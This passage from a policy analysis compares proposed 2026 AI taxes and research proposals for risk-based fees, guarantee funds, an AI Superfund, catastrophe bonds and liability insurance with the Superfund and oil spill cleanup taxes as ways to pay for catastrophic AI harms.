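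A modest fund is reasonable if the companies that could cause a catastrophe can pay most of the cost themselves. The rules in 2010 did not ensure this. An offshore operator had unlimited liability for cleanup but had to prove only that it could pay $35 million to $150 million, depending on the size of its worst possible spill.

That July the House voted to abolish the limit on damages for offshore wells, but the Senate never voted on a similar bill. Abolishing the limit would have made large companies like BP liable for more, but it would have done little about small ones that could go bankrupt. The government would have had to require those companies to carry more insurance or offer other proof that they could pay.

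Opponents argued that insurers could not provide $10 billion of coverage for a well and that the cost would drive smaller companies out of offshore drilling. The first objection looked weaker after the insurer Munich Re advertised coverage of $10 billion to $20 billion in September 2010. The cost may well drive smaller companies out, but a company that cannot afford to insure its well would also leave the public to pay for a catastrophic spill.

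## Proposed levies on AI developers and how they compare

In 2026 members of Congress proposed several taxes on AI companies. Most would pay for jobs, dividends or public services, and none of the main bills sets money aside to repair catastrophic harm. The proposals that address very large or unrecoverable losses come mainly from researchers, and the most detailed of these would charge developers according to risk instead of at a flat rate.

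### A tax on tokens

On August 6, 2026, House Democrats Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced a bill to tax tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. A token is usually a short word or part of a longer one. The bill, the U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), went to the Committee on Education and Workforce and the Committee on Ways and Means.

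Under a proposed bill to tax AI tokens, a company would owe the larger of two amounts, which would start at 2 percent of the value of its tokens and 3 percent of its revenue from AI services and certain deals with affiliated companies (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*).

Suppose a company's models process tokens worth $10 billion a year and it earns $8 billion from AI. The token calculation gives $200 million and the revenue calculation gives $240 million, so it owes the larger amount, $240 million. If it gave away most of the service and earned only $2 billion, the revenue calculation would give $60 million, but the company would still owe $200 million on the tokens. A company therefore could not avoid most of the tax by offering a free chatbot.

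The rates would rise with unemployment. According to *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, PRIA's summary of the bill, the starting rates would apply when U-4 is at or below 5 percent. U-4 is an unemployment measure that also counts people who have stopped looking for work because they think there are no jobs for them. All the money would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration, which would give grants to create jobs in 17 areas, including child care and housing.

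The bill also covers open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company deploying one would owe the tax if it used the model to reduce its workforce costs (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026).

Linking the rate to unemployment would raise more money when more people need work. But unemployment can rise for reasons unrelated to AI, and every AI company would then pay more, including one whose products had replaced nobody. The starting rates apply even when unemployment is low. If companies sold $100 billion of AI services a year, they would owe at least $3 billion even if nobody had lost a job. This casts doubt on the computer scientist Serena Booth's argument, in the press release from Casar's office, that the tax will raise little revenue if predictions of mass job losses turn out to be wrong.

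### A tax paid in stock

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much larger tax in June 2026. Under his *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, an AI company would issue new shares to the government until the government owned half of it. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, and an investor who had owned 10 percent would then own 5 percent.

Sanders called this a "one-time" tax, according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*. But the company would owe more stock whenever it issued new shares. If it later gave its employees a million new shares, for example, it would have to give the government another million.

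The bill's tax covers companies with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI data centers, computing infrastructure, advanced robotics or large AI models. This definition is much broader than Osmonbekov's description of the tax as applying to OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and it could include chipmakers and cloud computing companies.

The idea of collecting an AI tax in stock came from earlier academic work. In *Sharing the Algorithm*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz proposed that generative AI companies make a one-time payment in shares, partly because many had built their models from copyrighted work without permission.

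The shares would go into a public fund that could pay out 5 percent of its average value each year, less its running costs. The money would pay for services such as health care, education and housing, and for direct payments to Americans. If the fund held $1 trillion, 5 percent would be $50 billion a year, or about $150 per person.

It is unclear where the cash for payouts would come from. The bill bars any payout that would require the fund to sell its shares, which leaves dividends as the obvious source. But Ramzanali (2026) notes in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable, so they are unlikely to pay large dividends soon.

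The fund would also be a poor reserve for an AI disaster, because its shares would probably lose value just when the country needed the money. The bill does forbid using the fund to rescue an insolvent AI company.

The government's vote is the part of the bill most relevant to safety. A seven-person commission would vote the government's shares and choose company directors, with public safety among its goals. Those directors could put safety ahead of profit without breaking their legal duties to shareholders. This would give the government much more direct influence over a company's precautions than an excise tax would.

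### Taxes on electricity and model size

Data centers, which house the computers that train and run AI models, use a lot of electricity. A bill that Representative Andrea Salinas introduced in August 2026 would tax that electricity at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour in data centers with more than 1 megawatt of capacity, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*.

A 100-megawatt data center running at full power all year would use 876 million kilowatt-hours and owe $8.76 million. That is about what a plant making 900,000 tons of ethylene a year owes in feedstock tax. Salinas expects her tax to raise $1.76 billion a year, slightly more than the two Superfund taxes together provided for fiscal 2026. The money could go toward public lands, affordable housing, infrastructure and the cleanup of hazardous waste sites.

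Other lawmakers have taken similar approaches. Senator Ron Wyden proposed a tax on the gross receipts of data center operators, with help for displaced workers as a priority. Virginia lawmakers have already approved a tax tied directly to data center electricity use, which *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes as apparently the first of its kind in the United States.

Electricity is easy to measure because utilities already meter it. But Faivre and Cen point out that the electricity a data center uses for AI is hard to separate from what it uses for other work. Under Salinas's bill, a data center that streams movies would owe as much per kilowatt-hour as one that trains a dangerous model.

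In *Alaska Is a Model for Taxing AI as an Extracted Natural Resource*, Leahey proposes taxing an AI model's parameters, the numbers set during training. The tax is based on Alaska's severance tax, which companies owe when they extract oil. Leahey sees human knowledge as a public resource that AI companies extract, and would invest the revenue in a national wealth fund for future generations.

Leahey suggests starting at millionths or billionths of a penny per parameter and expects the levy to raise tens or hundreds of millions of dollars from each large model. Those rates would raise far less. At a millionth of a penny per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters would owe $10,000. Raising $10 million from it would take a rate a thousand times higher.

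The tax would also encourage companies to train smaller models on more data. A small model can use as much human knowledge as a large one and be just as dangerous. The comparison with oil is also weak, because training a model on a book doesn't use up the book the way burning oil uses up the oil.

### A fee based on the risk of each training run

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout 2024) offers the clearest contrast with a flat levy. It starts from an extreme version of the judgment-proof problem, in which an AI disaster is too large for any developer or private insurer to pay for. The government would therefore promise to cover such losses, an arrangement called an indemnity, and charge developers for it.

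Any developer that trained a model above a certain size would have to join the program and pay a fee for each training run. The program would measure size by "effective compute," the number of calculations in the run multiplied by a factor for the efficiency of the training methods.

A government agency would estimate how much harm various disasters would do, and a survey of experts would estimate how likely they were. Trout does not give a formula for the fee, but a simple version would add up the expected harm from each kind of disaster:

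fee = *p*<sub>1</sub>*H*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>*H*<sub>2</sub> + …

Here *p* is the chance that the model causes a particular disaster and *H* is the harm in dollars. Suppose the experts put the chance of a $100 billion cyberattack at 1 in 2,000 and the chance of a $5 trillion pandemic at 1 in 100,000. Each adds $50 million to the fee, for a total of $100 million. If better safeguards halved the chance of the cyberattack, the fee would fall to $75 million, whereas a flat levy would stay the same.

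#### Getting honest estimates

AI developers know more than the government about their own models, so Trout wants them to take part in the survey. But they would have a reason to understate the risk, so Trout proposes paying respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004.

Each expert gives an answer and predicts how many other experts will give each possible answer. An answer earns a high score if it turns out to be more common than the experts predicted:

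score for an answer = ln(actual share ÷ predicted share)

Suppose the experts predict that 20 percent of them will put a risk at 1 in 1,000, but 30 percent actually do. That answer scores ln(1.5), or about 0.41. If they predict that 50 percent will say 1 in 100,000 but only 40 percent do, that answer scores about −0.22. The full method also rewards experts for accurately predicting how the others will answer.

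The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who privately believes the risk is 1 in 1,000 will tend to expect that answer to be more common than other people predict. Telling the truth therefore looks like the best way to earn a high score, as long as most others are also honest.

The scores can be calculated without waiting for a disaster, which is a big advantage when disasters are very rare. But the method only encourages experts to report what they believe, so it cannot correct a mistaken view of a new technology that most of them share.

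A $10,000 reward for honesty would also matter little to a developer that could save $25 million in fees by understating a risk. Trout suggests making the rewards much larger, or ignoring a developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee. Most respondents would be independent experts, and the government would fine developers for colluding and would reward whistleblowers.

Ignoring a developer's answers about itself would still leave it with a reason to exaggerate its competitors' risks, because its answers about them would affect their fees. Trout sees this rivalry as useful because it would discourage developers from agreeing to give low estimates, but it could also push the fees too high.

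#### How much the fee would vary

The proposal is unclear about how much a careful developer would save. Trout refers to "individualized" fees but also recommends basing the fee on effective compute. The sample survey question asks only how likely a disaster is from a model trained with a given amount of compute. If the survey asked nothing else, a careful developer and a careless one would owe the same fee for training runs of the same size. Both might pay less if safety research made everyone's models safer, but neither would gain much by being more careful than the other.

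Trout makes a similar criticism of the fees that the government charged nuclear plants for indemnity. The government multiplied each plant's maximum power output by a fixed number, so an operator could lower its fee only by designing a smaller plant. The AI survey would have the same problem unless its questions covered particular developers and their precautions.

Charging by risk matters more for Trout's program than for the Superfund taxes, because the government would take on some of the developers' losses. The short-lived Post-closure Liability Trust Fund would have done the same for landfill owners.

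#### Spending the fees

Trout recommends using the fees to help pay for safety research. Developers would choose projects to support, and the government would add money under a formula called quadratic financing. If contributors give *c*<sub>1</sub>, *c*<sub>2</sub> and so on, the project receives:

total funding = (√*c*<sub>1</sub> + √*c*<sub>2</sub> + …)<sup>2</sup>

If four developers each gave $1 million, a project would receive $16 million, including $12 million from the government. If one developer gave $4 million, the project would receive only that $4 million. The formula favors research that helps many developers, since each of them would otherwise prefer to let the others pay for it.

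Money spent on research can't compensate victims, so the government would need another source of money after a disaster. The oil fund, by contrast, saves its receipts for future spills. As Trout acknowledges, even the government could not pay compensation after a disaster that killed everyone, so only the fee's effect on precautions would matter.

Trout also recommends an expiration date or another way to reduce the government's role over time. An expiration date would force Congress to review an untested program, but Congress may also let the charge lapse without deciding that the risk has gone away, as it did with the oil spill tax.

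### Guarantee schemes for AI

An earlier paper, *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi 2020, first released in 2019), focused mainly on compensation. It suggested "AI guarantee schemes" funded at least partly by the AI industry. The idea came from guarantee schemes in finance, such as those that repay depositors when a bank fails.

The concern was that courts usually hold people responsible only for harm they could have foreseen. Some machine learning systems behave in ways their makers could not reasonably predict, so a victim might lose in court even though the system clearly caused the harm. A guarantee scheme would pay quickly in such cases, or when a lawsuit was too expensive or complicated to be worthwhile.

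The oil fund plays a similar role when the government cannot identify who spilled the oil. Erdélyi and Erdélyi saw such schemes as a backup to liability law and also wanted to make the cost of developing AI more predictable. They opposed using strict liability just to ensure that somebody paid, because they thought it would discourage useful innovation.

### The "AI Superfund" and the climate laws

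*Building an AI Superfund* (Frazier, 2024) proposes that states bill AI companies for the public cost of harms the companies helped cause. Despite its name, the proposal follows Vermont's climate law, which bills fossil fuel companies for past greenhouse gas emissions. It differs from the 1980 Superfund taxes, which charged companies a fixed rate for the chemicals and oil they handled each year.

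Suppose a state spent $1 billion recovering from cyberattacks and experts traced 40 percent of the damage to AI models. Under Frazier's proposal, AI developers would owe $400 million, and a developer responsible for half of the AI-related damage would owe $200 million. The proposal would also charge large companies for the cost of helping workers they had replaced with AI.

Frazier admits that being able to trace the attacks is a big assumption, but thinks dividing the bill may be easier than it looks because a few companies make most of the leading models. That helps identify who might pay but doesn't determine each company's share, since a popular model with good safeguards may contribute to fewer attacks than an obscure one without them.

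The plan is closer to the Superfund's liability law than to its taxes. It could give developers a reason to be careful, if the amount each was charged depended on the harm it caused. But it would collect nothing in advance, so a developer that went bankrupt after a disaster would leave its share unpaid.

Frazier advised policymakers to watch how the climate laws fared in court. New York passed its law in 2024 to collect $75 billion over 25 years from companies linked to emissions between 2000 and 2024, according to *Climate Superfund Ruling Limits New York Law* (Jones, 2026). Two federal judges have so far ruled against it, on August 31 and September 23, 2026.

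The first ruling found that the federal Clean Air Act bars the state from imposing this liability. The judge also barred demands on foreign producers because they would interfere with federal control of foreign affairs (Holland & Knight, 2026). New York is appealing both decisions (*New York appeals climate Superfund rulings with $75 billion funding plan*, 2026).

The Trump administration sued Vermont over its law in May 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States of America v. State of Vermont*. The case was still pending in early September 2026, when CT Mirror (2026) reported that lawmakers in at least 12 other states had proposed similar laws. The Supreme Court could also affect the outcome through *Suncor Energy v. Boulder County*, a related climate case it was due to hear on October 5, according to Jones Day's *Federal Court Holds New York's Climate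 Superfund Law Preempted by CAA* (2026).

The part of the New York ruling based on the Clean Air Act would not directly block a state AI Superfund, because the Act does not cover harm from AI. The part based on foreign affairs could matter if a state tried to bill a Chinese developer. A federal law would avoid both conflicts, because they arise from limits on what states can do.

### The proposals beside the cleanup taxes

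The table compares the main AI proposals with the three cleanup taxes.

| Charge | What it applies to | Who pays | How the rate works | What the money is for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedstock tax | 42 chemicals and imported substances made from them | Chemical makers, importers and some users | Fixed dollars per ton for each chemical | Contaminated sites |
| Superfund petroleum tax | Crude oil and imported petroleum products | Mainly refineries and importers | 18 cents a barrel in 2026 | Contaminated sites |
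| Oil spill tax (expired at the end of 2025) | Crude oil and imported petroleum products | Mainly refineries and importers | 9 cents a barrel | Oil spills |
| House token bill | AI tokens or revenue | Large AI companies and some users of open-weight models | 2% of token value or 3% of revenue, rising with unemployment | Jobs |
| Sanders bill | Ownership of AI companies | Companies with over $200 million in AI receipts | Half of all stock | Payments to Americans and public services |
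| Salinas bill | Data center electricity | Data centers over 1 megawatt | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Housing, infrastructure, public lands and waste sites |
| Leahey's tax | Model parameters | AI companies | A tiny fixed amount per parameter | A public wealth fund |
| Trout's fee | Large training runs | AI developers | Experts' estimates of risk | Safety research, alongside a government indemnity |
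| Erdélyi and Erdélyi's schemes | Not specified | The AI industry, at least in part | Not specified | Victims who cannot recover their losses in court |
| Frazier's AI Superfund | Past harm from AI | AI developers and large companies that use AI | Each company's share of the harm | Public recovery costs |

Nobody appears to have proposed an AI levy modeled explicitly on the Superfund taxes or the oil spill tax. Salinas's bill has the most similar rate, a fixed charge per physical unit, but its purpose is quite different. The guarantee schemes are closer in purpose but have no rate.

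Ramzanali's list of 34 possible taxes shows how little of the debate is about disasters, since none of their names refers to accidents, insurance or catastrophic risk. The list has ten taxes on data centers, ten on AI companies and products, five general tax reforms, four taxes on automation, three on data and two on chips. Casar's press release quotes Ramzanali in support of the House token bill.

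Some groups concerned about catastrophic harm from AI have proposed liability instead of a levy. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) offers a model bill that would make frontier AI developers strictly liable for such harm. The company that caused a disaster would bear the cost, but victims could collect only what that company and its insurers could pay.

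### Choosing what to tax

What to tax depends on the purpose of the tax. Faivre and Cen give three reasons to tax AI: to discourage harmful activity, to share AI's costs and gains more evenly, and to pay for government oversight. A tax on tokens could work reasonably well for sharing costs and gains but do little to prevent a catastrophe.

Faivre and Cen argue that it makes sense to tax close to the customer when harm grows with use, but earlier when the harm comes from production and is hard to reverse, as when a developer releases a powerful model without safeguards. By this reasoning, a charge on training or release suits catastrophic risk better than a charge on each token, because a single use of a model could do enormous damage while billions of others do none.

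They also recognize that estimates of a catastrophe's probability and cost are speculative. This is a serious objection to a tax rate meant to match expected harm, but a much weaker one to a tax that only has to pay for oversight. Congress provided up to $10 million in fiscal 2026 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which works on testing AI. Two 100-megawatt data centers would owe more than that under Salinas's bill.

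A tax on profits would not require defining a token or a training run, but Ramzanali points out that the leading AI companies owe no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. A tax on revenue, tokens or electricity would raise money from them now.

An expert quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* doubts that governments can identify a single token well enough to tax it. Different models split the same text into different numbers of tokens, so a fixed charge per token would be arbitrary. The House bill reduces this problem by taxing the tokens' value, though officials would still have to estimate the value of tokens that a company gave away or used itself.

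Economists also worry about taxing AI that businesses use to make other things. *Future tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood 2026) argues for distinguishing final AI services from productive investments. If a hospital and its suppliers all used taxed AI, the tax could build up at each stage, much as the feedstock tax spreads from chemicals to fertilizer to food.

Another objection is that a levy might drive companies abroad. Leddy reports that the Cato Institute's Scott Lincicome expects data centers to go overseas if the United States blocks them, taking jobs and tax revenue with them. A small tax is much less likely to have this effect than a ban, and Lincicome expects companies to keep building data centers even without subsidies. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) argues that a token tax at the point of sale would reduce the problem, because it would apply where customers use AI, wherever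 the computers are. A fee on training would be easier to avoid, since a company could train a model abroad and then sell access to it in the United States. To prevent this, the government would have to make paying the fee a condition of selling there.

Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, complain that lawmakers are choosing a tax without first asking what they are trying to achieve. Leddy reports that the pair expect a special AI tax to slow the adoption of AI without raising enough to solve the nation's debt problem, and that they would rather change how the country taxes capital in general. Patel and Aparna Mathur later reviewed the options in Brookings' *Taxing artificial intelligence* (2026). Broader taxes make sense if the goal is revenue, but a general tax on capital would give a developer no particular reason to make its models safer.

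Faivre and Cen mention giving a tax credit to companies that meet safety benchmarks, a simple way to make an ordinary tax depend partly on precautions. If the standard tax were $100 million and passing an independent safety test earned a 30 percent credit, a developer could gain up to $30 million a year by passing. The government would not need to estimate the probability of a disaster, but it would need a test that careless developers could not easily pass.

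## Whether the precedent supports a levy on frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers are the few companies that build the most capable AI models. The argument for charging them in advance, as Congress charged oil and chemical companies, has five premises:

1. Some harms from AI may cost more than the developer responsible can pay.
2. A small group of developers creates much of the risk.
3. The government can measure something that stands in for the risk, as barrels do for oil.
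4. Money collected early can repair the harm or limit it.
5. Congress can keep the levy in force until the country needs the money.

Writers on AI liability have defended the first two premises and parts of the fourth. The fifth premise and the comparisons with barrels and tons are inferences from the history of the two cleanup funds.

That history gives fair support to a modest fund for emergency response and for losses of up to a few billion dollars. It gives much less support to a fund for catastrophes, and almost none to the idea that a flat levy would make developers careful.

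### Losses larger than a developer

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) uses two past disasters to show how large the losses from AI could be. Hurricane Katrina caused an estimated $125 billion in damage, and the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Friedman thinks that an AI system could help someone do even more harm, by attacking infrastructure or spreading a virus, and that no AI company could pay for it alone.

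In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (December 2025), Trout considers a smaller loss of $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay that much. Several startups probably could not, and Trout is unsure whether investors would rescue OpenAI or Anthropic after a disaster.

Those estimates are out of date. Trout put Anthropic's revenue at about $2 billion a year, but the company made $17 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to a securities filing. Not much of that is spare cash, since the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the same quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

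Trout also doubts that a lack of assets is the main reason developers take too little care, and puts more weight on the race for market share. Trout does not expect that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would run OpenAI and xAI very differently if the companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. This is a strong objection to a levy meant to change how developers behave, but it matters less for one meant to pay victims, who need the money whatever caused the accident.

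### A few developers or many

A few hundred companies pay the cleanup taxes, but there are far fewer frontier AI developers. The Future of Life Institute's model liability bill covers only general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations, the basic calculations computer chips perform.

But other developers catch up quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, anything the leading models can do will likely be widely available without restrictions in less than a year. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, examined more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed to reach a given test score had fallen about tenfold in a year.

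Puri also estimated the computing power needed for disinformation, voice-cloning fraud and similar abuses. Ten V100s, which are older Nvidia data center chips, would have been enough for any campaign in the study, and someone could buy all ten secondhand for a few thousand dollars. Puri admits that models this small may not yet be good enough to carry out the campaigns. These crimes are also much smaller than the disasters that would bankrupt a large developer.

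The oil fund suggests a partial answer, since it pays even when nobody can identify the spiller. An AI fund could similarly pay for damage from an attack by a model that nobody can trace. The leading developers would then pay for harm that others caused, so "the polluter pays" would describe this levy no more accurately than it describes the Superfund taxes.

A levy is harder to apply when harm crosses national borders. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, it is legally unclear how much the American developer owes. An American levy would collect money from that developer, but a fund for harm in the United States would pay the patients nothing. Conversely, a foreign model with no American customers could attack an American power grid without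 its developer having paid the levy.

### What could stand in for a barrel

Barrels are a crude measure of risk, but the number a tanker carries limits how much oil it can spill. The amount of computing used to develop an AI model sets no similar limit on the damage the model can do.

| Base | Why it is easy to use | How it could miss risk |
|---|---|---|
| Barrels of oil | Refineries already count them | A safe shipment owes as much as a risky one |
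| Tons of chemicals | Producers already weigh what they sell | The harm depends on how customers handle the waste |
| Training compute | Developers keep records of their computing | A smaller or modified model may be more dangerous |
| Tokens | Companies count them for billing | A model can do harm before anyone sells access to it |
| Chips | They are physical goods that companies buy and sell | The same chip can run a harmless model or a dangerous one |
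| Revenue | Companies already report it | A free or unreleased model may earn nothing |

Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, looks like the closest match for catastrophic risk. Developers could owe the levy before releasing a model, and larger training runs have often produced more capable models. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes several ways in which the connection is weakening:

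- better algorithms achieve the same performance with less compute;
- a finished model can do better if it spends more computing on each answer;
- developers can use a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities;
- fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model, typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute of the original training.

Suppose a developer owed $10 million for training a model. Someone who fine-tuned it for cyberattacks would owe less than $100,000 at the same rate, although the new version might be much more dangerous.

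The levy would also depend on which calculations counted as training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. A levy on final runs would therefore have charged OpenAI less for the newer model. Counting experiments would probably reverse this, since the total compute used to develop GPT-5 was probably higher than for GPT-4.5, but developers would then also owe money for failed ideas and safety research.

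Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem of small models. Puri found that ordinary work, such as predicting protein structures and transcribing customer calls, took more computing than any of the harmful campaigns. A threshold low enough to cover the campaigns would therefore also cover hospitals and call centers.

Faivre and Cen point out that a token tax misses the training of the original model. If a model escaped its developer's control during testing, the developer might not have paid any tax on it. A fixed charge per token would also be hard to maintain. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) mentions an estimate that token prices have been falling roughly two-hundredfold a year. At that pace, a charge that began at 1 percent of the price would be 200 percent of it a year later.

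A tax on chips would be hard to avoid in the United States, but a developer could rent chips abroad. The tax would also raise nothing from Puri's ten old chips, because somebody bought them years ago.

Revenue is the best of these bases for raising money. In the model from *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, a levy on AI revenue raises the same amount wherever the servers are, as long as the country taxes what companies earn from customers within its borders. The United States already does something similar with oil by taxing gasoline from foreign refineries when it enters the country.

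Revenue is a poor guide to danger. A company that spent $5 billion a year on computing and had no product would owe nothing under a levy on revenue, but $50 million under a 1 percent levy on computing costs. The choice matters less for a company with many customers. At its recent pace, Anthropic would owe about $400 million a year under a levy on computing costs, or $680 million under a levy on revenue.

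Irwin and colleagues prefer taxing tokens to taxing compute, partly because they think a compute tax is more likely to hold back innovation. But if the largest training runs are the main danger, discouraging some of them may be an advantage.

One compromise would be to use training compute to decide who pays and revenue to decide how much. This would exempt small companies and make the amount easy to calculate, though a company like Alphabet would have to work out how much of its search revenue came from AI. Faivre and Cen warn that companies would restructure to stay below any such threshold, so Congress would have to let regulators update it.

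### What money could repair

After a cyberattack that shut down hospitals and banks, a fund could replace lost income, compensate injured patients and pay technicians to restore computers while the courts decided who was responsible. This would help because, as Tran notes, people harmed by AI often find it very hard to prove who was at fault.

The oil and chemical funds are a poor precedent for dealing with catastrophic harm from AI, because they mainly pay for cleanup after the harm has happened. If an engineered virus killed millions of people, money could support their families but could not undo the deaths, so compensation would address only a small part of the problem. A fund would be useless if people permanently lost control of AI systems that were acting against them.

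The oil fund pays for crews and floating barriers while a spill is still spreading, which limits the damage. A fund financed by a levy on frontier AI developers could also spend early, on emergency teams, spare equipment for the power grid and stockpiles of protective masks. It could also pay government experts to test models before developers release them.

Even a small levy would greatly increase the money available for government testing of AI. Faivre and Cen report that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs the federal center for testing AI, asked for $73 million for its AI work in fiscal 2027. A levy that raised $680 million a year would provide more than nine times as much. Faivre and Cen also note that tobacco companies pay fees that help fund their own federal regulation. Those fees are a closer precedent for funding oversight than the Superfund taxes.

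Prevention would only have to reduce the risk slightly to justify spending $680 million a year. The spending would break even if it lowered the annual chance of a $1 trillion disaster by about 1 in 1,470, or the chance of a disaster as expensive as the pandemic by about 1 in 23,500. Nobody knows whether more testing would reduce the risk by that much, or whether the risk is that high to begin with.

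Funding prevention therefore strengthens the case for a levy, especially for harms that no fund could repair. But most of the money would be spent as it was collected, leaving little for victims. Congress could also pay for prevention from general revenue, so supporters would still have to explain why AI developers and their customers should pay instead.

### How far the money would go

Anthropic's revenue is $17 billion a quarter, or $68 billion a year, so a 1 percent levy on it would raise $680 million. The oil spill tax of 9 cents a barrel raised roughly $500 million a year from the whole oil industry. The AI levy would be heavier relative to price, since 9 cents is only 0.15 percent of a $60 barrel.

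The table shows how long each would take to pay for losses of different sizes, ignoring interest. The last column assumes that the developers covered by the levy have combined revenue five times Anthropic's.

| Loss | Oil spill tax | 1% levy on Anthropic | 1% levy on five times the revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 2 years | 1.5 years | 3.5 months |
| $67 billion, the cost of Deepwater Horizon | 134 years | 99 years | 20 years |
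| $1 trillion | 2,000 years | 1,471 years | 294 years |

A loss of $1 trillion is close to existing estimates for extreme cyberattacks. Trout's 2025 paper lists two studies that put the cost to the American economy at $1.02 trillion and $1.1 trillion over five years.

Faster revenue growth or a higher rate would raise more money. If Anthropic's revenue doubled every year, the 1 percent levy would raise about $21 billion in its first five years. On revenue five times Anthropic's current level, a 2 percent levy could raise $67 billion in about ten years. Raising $1 trillion in the same time would take a levy of about 29 percent.

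A new fund would have little money if a disaster came early. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds instead. Investors would put money into an account, and each developer would pay them yearly. After a disaster, the money in the account would go toward paying for the damage, and the investors would lose it.

The proposal estimates that five developers each paying $10 million a year could get $350 million to $500 million of coverage immediately. A fund collecting the same $50 million a year would need seven to ten years to save that much.

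The bonds would be expensive, however. Developers would pay 10 to 14 percent of the coverage each year, while the proposal assumes an expected loss of only 2 percent. A fund would keep the difference, so it would probably be cheaper over several decades. Congress could require bonds at first and reduce them as the fund grew. Even if the bond market later reached the $3 billion to $5 billion hoped for in AI Frontiers, it would cover only a small part of a catastrophe.

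### Whether Congress would keep the levy

Congress has repeatedly let the cleanup taxes lapse, even though it knew spills and contaminated sites would continue. A levy for a disaster that had never happened would be harder to defend. Faivre and Cen add that AI companies have the money and technical knowledge to weaken such a tax, while the people it would protect are too scattered to organize.

An early lapse would do more damage to an AI fund than to the oil fund, which already had billions saved. If the levy on Anthropic ended after two years, the fund would have less than $1.4 billion.

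Congress could enact the levy without an end date, as it did when it revived the Superfund petroleum tax. Opponents would then have to pass a bill to stop it. Faivre and Cen point out that budget reconciliation, a special procedure for tax and spending bills, lets the Senate pass a tax with a simple majority. But a later Senate could use the same procedure to repeal the tax.

This is a serious problem for a fund that needs decades to build up, but much less of a problem for one that needs only two or three years of receipts to pay for emergency response and medium-sized losses.

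### A flat rate or a risk-based rate

Even if Congress kept the levy, it would have to decide whether careful developers should pay less. Experts disagree widely about the size of the risk. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median estimate of the chance that AI causes an extinction-level event was 5 percent. A tenth put it at 25 percent or more.

Disagreement like this would make a risk-based fee such as Trout's very hard to set. Suppose one expert puts a developer's annual chance of causing a $100 billion disaster at 1 in 10,000 and another puts it at 1 in 100. The first estimate gives a fee of $10 million and the second gives $1 billion.

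A flat levy avoids the argument but does not reward precautions. Faivre and Cen worry that developers might treat a tax as permission to carry on as before.

Experts may find it easier to agree on which developer is more careful than on the chance of a disaster. Congress could decide how much money the fund needs and then divide the bill partly by safety, without anyone having to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose two developers each have $50 billion in revenue and the fund needs $1 billion a year. Under a flat levy of 1 percent, each would owe $500 million. If the safer one paid 0.5 percent and the other 1.5 percent, they would owe $250 million and $750 million, and the fund would still get $1 billion.

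AI Frontiers suggests something similar for its bonds, with a surcharge that depends on an independent safety index. The index would be hard to check because there is no record of AI catastrophes to compare it with, whereas Michigan's insurers could learn from many tank leaks. Large discounts would therefore be risky at first, since they might reward developers for doing well on a bad test.

Insurers would have the same problem. Trout accepts in a 2025 paper that they may have to base premiums on simple facts, such as the size of a company's operations. Such premiums would have much the same weakness as a flat levy on revenue, but an insurer can also refuse to cover a developer until it adopts particular safeguards.

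### Adding liability and insurance

Trout's 2025 paper ranks national compensation funds like the oil fund as the worst form of insurance in terms of moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay. Trout thinks such funds are reasonable only alongside strict regulation.

This criticism is overstated for the oil fund, which can recover its payments from spillers, at least up to their liability caps. It applies better to the state tank funds. An AI fund could avoid most of the problem by paying victims quickly and then recovering the money from the developer, without a cap.

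A flat levy would not give AI developers a financial reason to be careful, but it would not remove the main one if they were also liable for the disasters their models cause. The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill would cover, among other disasters, those that cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Under the bill, a developer that released an open model would be liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes from later versions of it.

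Compulsory insurance would help with developers that could not pay. Trout recommends at least about $2 billion of coverage for specific catastrophic risks, preferably from a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Insurers told Trout that a few hundred million dollars of coverage might cost 6 to 10 percent of the coverage limit each year, and that few would offer much more than $500 million. At the same rate, $2 billion of coverage would cost a developer $120 million to $200 million a year. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research but would probably gain from such a rule.

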